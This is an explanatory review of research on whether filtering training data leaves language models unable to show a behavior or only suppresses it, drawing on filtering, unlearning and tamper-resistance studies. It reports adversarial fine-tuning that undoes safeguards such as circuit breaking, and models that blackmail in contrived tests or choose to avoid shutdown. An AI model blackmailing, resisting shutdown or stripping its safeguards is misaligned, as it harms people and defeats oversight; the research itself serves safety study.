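# Telling absent from suppressed behaviors in models trained on filtered data

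## What filtering does and why a silent model proves little

Data filtering is the removal of chosen material from a language model's training text. Developers filter to keep dangerous knowledge or bad conduct out of the model, and they commonly test it afterward and report that the unwanted behavior no longer appears. Such a report doesn't show whether the model is unable to produce the behavior or just doesn't produce it under ordinary prompts. The difference matters because other people may later make a special effort to draw the behavior out.

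GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is an early example of a model showing some ability in a language that its training data was filtered to exclude. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe training it on about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, after deliberately removing pages that were not in English. They then tested it on translation between English and French. Each prompt gave several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign for the model to continue. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, GPT-2 got 5 from English into French, slightly worse than word-for-word substitution from an automatically built dictionary. It got 11.5 from French into English, which was better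 than several systems built to translate without paired texts but below the best such system, which scored 33.5.

The result surprised the researchers, who ran a language detector over the training text. It found 10 megabytes of French, about one part in 4,000 of the text and roughly 500 times less than such translation systems normally learned from. The French had survived inside English pages, such as a news report that quoted a Canadian politician and then translated him, or a piece whose writer remarked that the word "perfume" is better in French. A filter that sorts whole pages by language lets these through. Radford and colleagues attributed the higher score, 11.5, to the model's strong English, so it reflects a little French and a good deal of English. Similarly, a filtered model, meaning one trained on data from which someone removed examples of a chosen topic or behavior, may have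 learned from a few remaining examples and much related material.

### Where filtering fits in training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of general-purpose AI, describes training as a series of stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and the model learns to predict how a text continues. The resulting base model will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on a smaller set of demonstrations, such as conversations in which an assistant answers a question well or declines a dangerous one. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones.

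Developers filter pretraining data because a model that learns to predict human text also learns to predict bullies and swindlers, and may go on to write as they do. Text about machines may have a similar effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on web text with most discussion of AI removed, including stories about villainous machines such as HAL 9000. They then described situations to each model and offered two actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown, was harmful but would help an AI with goals of its own. The unfiltered model picked the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Filtering therefore shifted the model's default, but a two-way choice records only which action a model favors. A model that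 always picked the good action might still be able to carry out the harmful one.

Developers also filter data to keep information out of models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reason they gave was the weakness of unlearning, which means training a finished model to remove something it has already learned. They also proposed removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage, which they hoped would make models both less capable of such behavior and less inclined to it. If a model then behaves well in a test, either effect could be the reason.

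The simplest filter is a list of keywords. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used one as the first stage of a filter for biology that might help in making weapons. According to a plain-language account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, the list held about 6,000 terms, and the researchers checked more than 400 million documents against it. About nine in ten documents contained too few of the terms to raise a flag and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on labeled examples to score text as dangerous or harmless, and the researchers dropped whatever scored above a threshold. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

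Keyword lists take little compute, but they ignore context. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that "virus" may be a term from medicine or computer security. A classifier handles context better, but it requires choosing a threshold. A low threshold removes harmless science along with the dangerous text, while a high one leaves more of the dangerous text in. Some gets through either way. Rathi and Radford, who also led the GPT-2 work, cite the French fragments as a reason to filter single tokens (the words or word-pieces a model reads) instead of whole documents.

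People outside a company can rarely check any of this, so they have to rely on the model's behavior. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of a model it released for download. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at the public statements of several large developers and found none that gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how it judged the outcome.

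### Three explanations of silence

When a filtered model does not show the behavior, the cause may be that the behavior is absent, suppressed or readily learnable.

An absent behavior appears only after an intervention that supplies what the behavior requires. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions poorly from memory but well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The second result is not evidence against absence, because the passage supplied the knowledge.

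A suppressed behavior is one the model has learned but does not show by default. It returns after an intervention that teaches the model little about it. GPT-2's French is an example. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach French vocabulary, so the model must have learned it in training. Documents that a filter misses can leave a model with a suppressed behavior. So can later training that teaches a model to refuse, since this may hide an ability without removing it.

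A readily learnable behavior falls between absent and suppressed. The model never learned it as such but can quickly put it together from other things it did learn. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives some idea of how far this can go. It describes a model fine-tuned only on distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, which could afterwards state that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, though no document had named it. These hints were supplied on purpose, whereas the hints in a filtered training set are whatever the filter happened to leave, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. It does show that removing every explicit statement of a fact may not remove the fact. The line between learnable and suppressed also looks blurry, because the model may have already connected the hints during training, in which case it has learned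 the fact and is no longer just able to learn it easily.

Ordinary prompts cannot show whether a behavior is absent, suppressed or readily learnable, because the model's output would be the same in all three cases. Suppose an evaluator asks a filtered model a thousand everyday questions and the behavior never appears. If that result was about equally likely in all three cases, it barely changes the odds among them, and another thousand similar questions would not help. A different sort of prompt might help, and even a small change can make a large difference. When Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on summarizing news articles, they put "TL;DR:" after each article as a hint. Without the hint, the model's average score fell from 21.4 to 15.0.

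A model may also fail to show a behavior because it is too weak to produce it, whatever its training data held. The usual safeguard is a matched model with the same design and amount of training, but on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues trained their models in such pairs, drawing the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. If only the unfiltered model shows the behavior, the filter made the difference, but if neither does, we learn nothing about the filter.

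### Why the base model needs its own test

Many developers filter the data and also train the finished model to behave, which makes silence even harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered sexual content and personal information out of the pretraining data. They then trained a separate safety model from the same pretrained starting point and distilled it, together with a model trained for general ability, into the final product. If that product declines to write something, its answer alone doesn't show which step was responsible.

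Refusal is especially uninformative about whether a model lacks an ability or is suppressing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. But a model that lacks the ability can also refuse. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining and then trained the resulting models to decline health questions. The models trained with medical tokens removed entirely declined about twice as often as the unfiltered model, which had medical knowledge.

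The remedy is to test the base model before it is trained to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues worked with models that had no instruction training. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so the tester has to use a multiple-choice item or a run of examples. But a test of the final model alone cannot separate the filter's effects from those of later training. Tice and colleagues measured their models before and after post-training. It lowered the rate of harmful choices in the models that had started out worst, and slightly raised it in one pretrained on extra accounts of well-behaved AI.

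### Knowledge and disposition

What the developer removed matters too. Some behaviors depend on specific knowledge. An example from the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used is stating which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Other behaviors, such as blackmail, are dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way. A model that can write a persuasive letter and follow a story about an office affair already has the skills for blackmail, and the open question is whether it will use them that way.

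O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works well on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, and poorly on dispositions, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, gives some support to the claim about dispositions. The team fine-tuned a Gemini model on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts, and the fine-tuned model picked up the other's tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping the 540 prompts whose answers involved role-play made almost no difference, but replacing the answers to those same prompts with answers from different models got rid of the blackmail. The team thinks that once the clear examples are gone, neighboring ones "leak in" and fill the gap, though it could not tell whether the cause was milder versions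 of the behavior or something about the model's overall character. The experiment filtered only fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show whether a pretraining filter would fail in the same way.

### Searching for what a model does not show

To get more evidence than a model's silence, an evaluator has to attempt elicitation, which means deliberately trying to make the behavior appear. Prompting changes only the input, either with worked examples, as for GPT-2's French, or with odd strings of text that a computer search has found to work. Fine-tuning changes the model. Adversarial fine-tuning trains it further on the kind of material the filter removed, while benign fine-tuning trains it on something unrelated, such as Wikipedia articles. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it runs, without changing its parameters.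 In probing, the evaluator trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those activations to see what information can be read from them, so the model doesn't need to produce any output. Each method can mislead, most obviously fine-tuning, which may teach the model the behavior the evaluator was looking for.

Failing to elicit a behavior doesn't prove that the model lacks it. One success proves that the method used can produce the behavior, but a failure rules out only the attempts that were made. O'Brien and colleagues ran adversarial fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and was more than in any comparable study they knew of. They still wrote that such tests give only "a lower bound for the worst possible case behavior" and that other attacks would probably elicit more from their models. They also pointed out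 that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run several thousand more.

A negative result therefore means little unless evaluators report which prompts they tried, how much further training they did, and on what data. It means more if they also run the same search on a positive control, a model they know has the hidden behavior. GPT-2 would serve as a positive control for French. If a set of prompts draws no French out of GPT-2, then getting no French from another model with those prompts is no evidence that the other model lacks it.

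## The case that filtering leaves a model unable

Advocates of filtering base their case on where a model's knowledge comes from, not on its failure to answer. They argue that if a fact never appeared in the training text, and the model could not work it out from the rest, then the fact is not in the model and no amount of coaxing will bring it out. In their plain-language account, O'Brien and colleagues say, for example, that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if someone has removed all its refusals.

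On this view, safeguards that developers add after pretraining only hide a model's abilities. Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that an ability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it. Developers who try end up in an endless contest with attackers. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who introduced the "wrapper" idea and argued that a little training on a related task revives whatever the wrapper had hidden.

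This view can be tested. A filtered model and a model with a safeguard added later might answer biology questions equally badly. But if someone then trains both on the filtered-out material, the model with the safeguard should recover almost at once, because it still has the knowledge, while the filtered model should improve only as fast as it can learn. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one after such training, and they do not expect it to withstand an unlimited supply of good data. That limit doesn't weaken the argument, because a model that has to learn the material from new data lacked that knowledge before.

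### Training models without the biology

O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove knowledge that is fairly harmless itself but stands in for biology that could help someone make a weapon. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by subject experts, measures this stand-in knowledge, and its makers also released 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics. The team built its keyword list from 15,231 of these papers. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper and then checked each term separately. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the papers on dangerous topics rather than in general biology papers. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the remaining terms.

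On a labeled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents. Roughly half of what it flagged was harmless, since it includes terms like "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The classifier was meant to identify the harmless documents so they could be kept. The team trained it on about 198,000 examples, including papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because relevant knowledge on the web isn't always in papers. They also set a strict threshold, so the classifier rejected a document if it estimated a chance of just over 1% that any one passage contained dangerous content. Even the most thorough version of the filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

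The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a closing phase called annealing, mixed more web pages with instructions, encyclopedia articles and many academic papers. The team included the extra science partly so that the unfiltered model would do well on the biology test, leaving room for filtering to lower the score.

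The two filtered models that matter most had the same pretraining data but different annealing data. For the "strong filter" model, the team used the keyword list alone in both phases, which removed 9.36% of the annealing documents. For the "weak filter" model, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents during annealing, which reduced the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96%. The filtered models repeated a little of their remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

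### What the filtered models got wrong

A model can sometimes pick the right option on WMDP-Bio without seeing the question, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models all answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also ran a harder version in which the model was never shown the options together. They measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version. They tested general ability with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and with three tests of common sense and reading.

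| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options scored separately | MMLU | Average of the four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Filtering left general ability mostly intact. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak-filter model had a higher general average than the unfiltered one.

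The biology scores are more mixed than "near-random chance", the phrase O'Brien and colleagues use in the plain-language account. The strong-filter model did no better than guessing when the options were scored separately, but it was still ten points above chance on multiple choice. There, the filter had removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The remaining margin may come partly from skill at comparing options and partly from knowledge that got past the filter.

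O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower because the filter had removed exam-style text, leaving them worse at exams. They trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed near ten points. The team concluded that the filtered model's low score was most likely due to "genuine ignorance", and this control makes unfamiliarity with the format an unlikely cause.

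### Training on the removed papers

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a safeguard for finished models, to the unfiltered model. It had done best against tampering in an earlier comparison. Circuit breaking trains small add-on modules to scramble the activations that dangerous text produces while preserving those for harmless text. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway.

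Before any tampering, the circuit-broken models showed about as little biology knowledge as the filtered ones. They did slightly worse on the multiple-choice biology questions and slightly better when the options were scored separately. Both methods had similarly small effects on general ability. These scores alone would have given an evaluator little reason to prefer filtering.

The team then ran the 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, taking the models through the whole collection of papers twice. They did this four times, adjusting all the parameters in two runs and only small add-on modules in the other two. The collection was nearly ideal for an attacker because it included papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had used to write the questions.

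O'Brien and colleagues report that every model improved with tampering. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a small amount, while the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps, and the longest earlier attack the team listed ran for 3,000. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' performance.

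This is the best evidence for the view. Models that began with similar scores diverged under further training, in the direction the argument predicts. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the inference from slow recovery to missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they retested the released models and found that the filtered model's slower recovery can disappear or even reverse without any change in what the filter removed.

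A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is another reason to be careful with the scores. They expected teaching a model false biology to protect it better than filtering alone. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and mixed the results into the annealing data. The false papers seemed to slow later relearning slightly on multiple choice, but on other tests they often raised the filtered model's biology scores. Since wrong facts shouldn't teach right ones, the team suspects that the false papers made the model more familiar with biological language, which helped it exploit patterns in the questions. If so, some of the filtered models' gains from the real papers may not reflect knowledge either, and their final scores may overstate what they had learned.

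### Removing medicine word by word

Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine instead and aimed to keep biology, a neighboring subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

Filtering single tokens requires labels for single tokens, which are hard to obtain. The researchers ran documents through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features that people can often interpret. They selected 600 features that responded to medical content. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that responded more weakly, so that it would cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not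 just its last word. They used these labels to train a classifier that needed much less compute, and used that classifier to label the full training set.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering tokens. With masking, the model still read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaced each medical token with a blank marker. The researchers trained a third set of models on data with whole documents dropped. This method was less precise, because the document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, yet only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, and most of the documents it kept contained a few medical tokens.

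The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical tests, one from Indian medical entrance exams and one based on the United States licensing exam. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Smaller models were too weak, even without filtering, to show a difference on the medical tests.

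The researchers asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the written answers. It rated those from the token-filtered models at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The model trained without medical documents also named food but listed the wrong germs, and the model trained with masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Both filtered models gave specific but wrong answers rather than refusing, as one would expect if the knowledge were missing.

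Masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training instead of at the start, even though the model received no further training on the tokens that the filter caught. That fits the claim that what a model learns early is hard to remove later. They also flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by setting it to remove far more text, but this hurt performance on other subjects. The argument from missing knowledge therefore depends on how much the filter misses, and no filter in these studies was perfect.

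Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, using RMU, a method that pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject toward a random direction. At first the unlearned model seemed to know far less than the filtered ones, and its prediction error on medical text was three times that of the model trained with removal. But that error fell steeply within a couple of steps of fine-tuning on medical articles, and the unlearned model matched the unfiltered one after training on a thirteenth of the text that the removal model needed. So its higher error before fine-tuning did not mean that the knowledge had gone.

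Filtering by whole documents has looked less durable in later work. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data for models of up to about a billion parameters. Training on roughly 100,000 tokens of medical articles brought their largest filtered model level with the unfiltered one, and it took slightly more when they applied RMU on top of the filter. They measured how well the model predicted medical articles, and a model may improve at that by picking up the articles' style before it learns many of the facts. Even so, the result suggests that different kinds of filtering give different degrees of protection.

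### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report a more modest result for weapons-related text. Their unfiltered model answered 33.7% of harmful-knowledge questions correctly and their filtered model 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the filter cut the margin over guessing from 8.7 points to 5.8. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter cut that margin by about 42% on multiple-choice questions, so the two results are closer than the raw scores suggest, although the questions were different. Anthropic's filter left two-thirds of the margin, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to remove.

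The filtered model showed no significant loss on prose, code, general knowledge or harmless science. Mathematics results were noisier, and filtering helped at some settings but hurt at others.

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers on sample documents written by language models. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag, but it was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so the team settled on a much smaller fine-tuned model. A model trained on data filtered by the two classifiers in a two-step process scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the sample documents did not resemble real training text. A developer's report that its classifier is accurate is therefore weak evidence about what the model failed to learn.

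The team left fine-tuning for future work. Their experiment shows that filtering lowered a test score, but without a fine-tuning test like the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues ran, it can't show whether the knowledge was absent or only harder to reach.

### Small models and stand-in questions

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They studied one subject, in text-only models of a single size. The models were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training once they passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test and used the rest of its computing budget on filtering. On the 868 screened questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model only slightly larger, scored 65%. A filter that works on a model weak in biology might have less effect on one that can infer more from the remaining data.

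The questions are also limited because they test for facts related to dangerous work, while the work itself may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools over many steps. A low score is evidence that a model lacks certain facts, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't help someone do harm. The fine-tuning results remain a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get.

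Filtering could become more or less effective as models grow. In the experiments of Rathi and Radford, it had more effect on larger models, because the unfiltered ones gained more from the medical text as they grew. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that learn from protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them and left performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may eventually reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few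 examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful in its prompt. They recommend filtering as one safeguard among several.

The claim of inability also applies only to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this limit by trying to get two models to comply with harmful requests. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters and came from another research group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of one model's training data. Fine-tuning worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. Prompts containing examples of an assistant complying worked substantially better on the filtered model.

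## The case that filtering changes only the default behavior

Facts about viral vectors appear in a small number of documents, so a filter can probably catch most of them. Dispositions such as rudeness, flattery or a readiness to deceive are harder to isolate because much of what people write contains traces of them. A filter can remove open insults, but the remaining text will still include sarcasm, courtroom quarrels and novels with cruel characters. On this view, removing the clearest examples makes the behavior rarer under ordinary prompts, but the model can still produce it.

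If this is right, deleting the examples that most clearly show a trait should change little, because the model can still learn the trait from similar examples that remain. Adding examples of the opposite behavior should change much more.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested something close to this in June 2026. The team worked on supervised fine-tuning because that stage seems to matter most for its own models. In a companion update, Google DeepMind took two Gemini models straight from pretraining, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and found that they behaved much like the finished products across a range of safety tests. Filtering the fine-tuning data therefore looked promising, but in practice it often worked poorly. The team considered seven explanations:

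- Mild versions of the trait get past the filter, and the model generalizes from them to stronger versions.
- The answers carry a hidden signal from the model that wrote them, an effect known as subliminal learning.
- The model learned a "Gemini" character in pretraining, and fine-tuning data that identifies it as Gemini brings back that character's other traits.
- The model infers from the fine-tuning data as a whole what sort of assistant it should be, and that sort of assistant would have the trait.
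- The fine-tuning prompts don't settle how to act in the test situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Certain prompts push the model toward the trait, however good the answers to them are.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would change it.

To narrow these down, the team chose three traits that Gemini showed after supervised fine-tuning and other models did not. The first was a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. The second was date confusion, or doubting that the year is 2026 when summarizing documents from that year. The third was negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong.

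The team then took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model, and collected four sets of answers. One set was the answers Olmo had trained on, which two other open models had written. The team generated the other three with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. It then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The prompts and the starting model were the same every time, so any difference had to come from the answers.

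Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Flash trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on Olmo's. The results with Kimi and GLM followed the same pattern. Changing the answers was enough to remove these two traits, so pretraining had not made them permanent. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, whichever model had answered them, so it probably depends on something in Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts.

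The team then looked for the particular answers responsible. Replacing Gemini's answers to the 540 role-play prompts with Olmo's stopped the blackmail, but deleting them did not. The same was true of date confusion and the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. When the team instead started from Olmo's answers, using Gemini's for just the role-play prompts made Flash blackmail again, and using Gemini's for the date prompts brought back date confusion.

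Blackmail had many possible sources. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, all from a safety dataset and all refused by Gemini or Olmo, increased blackmail. The team guesses that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play, and that many parts of its data can pass on this inclination. If so, deleting any one part would still leave others that can pass it on.

However, replacing an answer is a stronger intervention than deleting it, because the 540 substitute answers also showed Flash how a different assistant handles role-play. The experiment is good evidence that deleting about 5% of the data is too little, but it doesn't show that blackmail would persist after a filter removed every answer with a trace of the trait. When the team replaced all of Gemini's answers, blackmail largely went away.

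Blackmail went away, at least as a default behavior. Olmo almost never noticed the chance to blackmail, so it may have behaved well only because it was a weak model. The version of Flash trained on Olmo's answers noticed the chance only slightly less often than the other versions of Flash, but was the least likely to take it. The training seems to have made Flash less inclined to blackmail, though it could still see how to do it.

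### Behaviors that coding examples bring out

In a second test, on the OLMo family, the researchers could search the fine-tuning data directly. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its usual data. They started from the "mid-trained" model, which had already been trained on ordinary pretraining data and then on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and instructions.

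They picked behaviors that became more common after fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users "your feelings are valid", and refusing requests. They then scored every training example for how much it seemed to contribute to each behavior. Some of their methods estimated an example's influence from the model's gradients (the adjustments that training on it would make), and others used the model's activations. In the simplest method, they had another language model judge each example.

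Rosser and Lee retrained the model after removing the 10% of examples with the highest scores, and again after removing the top 25%. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. They also trained the model on only coding problems or only reasoning problems, and most of the behaviors still appeared. Even removing the bold markers from the training documents did not make the retrained model use bold less often. This last result is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment.

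Refusal was the exception. Adding the examples judged most responsible for refusal to the coding data made the model start refusing again, so that behavior did depend on examples that could be identified.

To test whether the scoring methods work, Rosser and Lee built a dataset with a known bad source by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such narrow bad advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

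| How they chose the examples to remove | Bad examples removed, of 6,000 | Misbehavior after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based influence | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples, and misbehavior fell to zero even though it missed 163. That counts against the idea that a model will always learn a filtered trait from the examples that remain. Whether it does seems to depend on whether the trait has a distinct source, as it did here, or comes from all over the data.

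Rosser and Lee suspected that filtering failed on the ordinary behaviors because the mid-trained model already had most of them. This is hard to test directly, because a mid-trained model often doesn't act like an assistant. By one measure, the model acted like one in only 14.5% of its answers, compared with 49% for their fine-tuned version and 98% for the published one. A low score on a behavior could just mean that the model's answers were off topic.

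They avoided this problem by cutting off the published model's answers just before a behavior appeared, then having both the mid-trained model and the published one continue from the same opening. Most of the behaviors also appeared in the mid-trained model's continuations. The exceptions were refusal and telling users that their feelings are valid, which fine-tuning had taught.

Most of these behaviors therefore fit the definition of suppressed. Coding problems teach a model almost nothing about political balance, so a model that starts presenting both sides after training on code must have learned to do so earlier. Rosser and Lee think fine-tuning shifts the model into acting as an assistant, which also brings out the other habits it associates with that role.

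Mid-training probably explains part of this result. It had included an older set of demonstrations from which the developers built part of the fine-tuning data, so an advocate of filtering could say that the filter came too late. Rathi and Radford likewise found that masking medical text was far less effective when they began it partway through training. But mid-training doesn't explain why filtering hardly affected "your feelings are valid", which the model learned in fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee also started again from a model that had skipped mid-training, and after four times as much fine-tuning it showed mostly the same behaviors. Training it only on a narrow subject did leave it further from the fully fine-tuned version than before.

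Filtering has worked better on behaviors that a developer can trace to particular examples. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples that a probe flagged and retraining significantly reduced the compliance. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that this kind of fix kept the model's broader gains. Both this case and Rosser and Lee's exception concern refusal, perhaps because a limited set of recognizable examples teaches a model when to refuse.

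### Traits in text that never mentions them

A content filter will also fail if a trait can pass through text that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes answers cats.

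*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers picks up nearly the same shift, which also affects what it says about animals. Different models represent concepts in different directions, so the numbers should have little effect on an unrelated model.

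Google DeepMind used this limit to argue that subliminal learning did not cause its results. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started training from different random parameters, yet the traits still passed from 3.1 Pro to Flash. Flash also didn't simply copy its teacher. It blackmailed more often than 3.1 Pro but was less confused about dates.

The argument from different starting parameters has since become weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), which mainly studied small open models that differed in known ways, found that animal preferences can pass between models with different starting parameters, though the effect is much smaller. Among runs in which the student named the animal more readily than every comparison student, the median increase in probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8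 points when both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they adjusted all of a model's parameters, whereas Nief and colleagues had reported that it happens only when training adjusts small add-on modules (LoRA). Nief and colleagues had also found that transfer usually weakened or vanished if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

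The replacement experiment is stronger evidence against subliminal learning as the explanation for Gemini's traits. If a hidden signal ran through all of Gemini's answers, replacing 5% to 7% of them should have left most of the signal in place. But the traits went away when the team replaced answers about role-play or dates, so the content of those answers probably mattered.

Other experiments suggest an intermediate case, in which ordinary, meaningful text carries a disposition that a reader would not notice. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. They had both versions answer the same science and reasoning questions and kept only correct answers, none of which involved a harmful request. They then trained smaller models on one set of answers or the other and tested them as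 managers who had to choose between an objective and people's safety.

A student built on IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 52% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28% after learning from the other. For a Qwen2.5 student, the figures were 59% and 31%. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, often on everyday words like "how" or "rather" that no filter for harmful content would flag. Leaving those positions out of training narrowed the gap by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5.

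The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and it nearly vanished for the Granite student. The students' willingness to carry out harmful requests also did not change in a consistent direction. Tang and Yen therefore show that a disposition can pass through harmless answers, but not that it always will.

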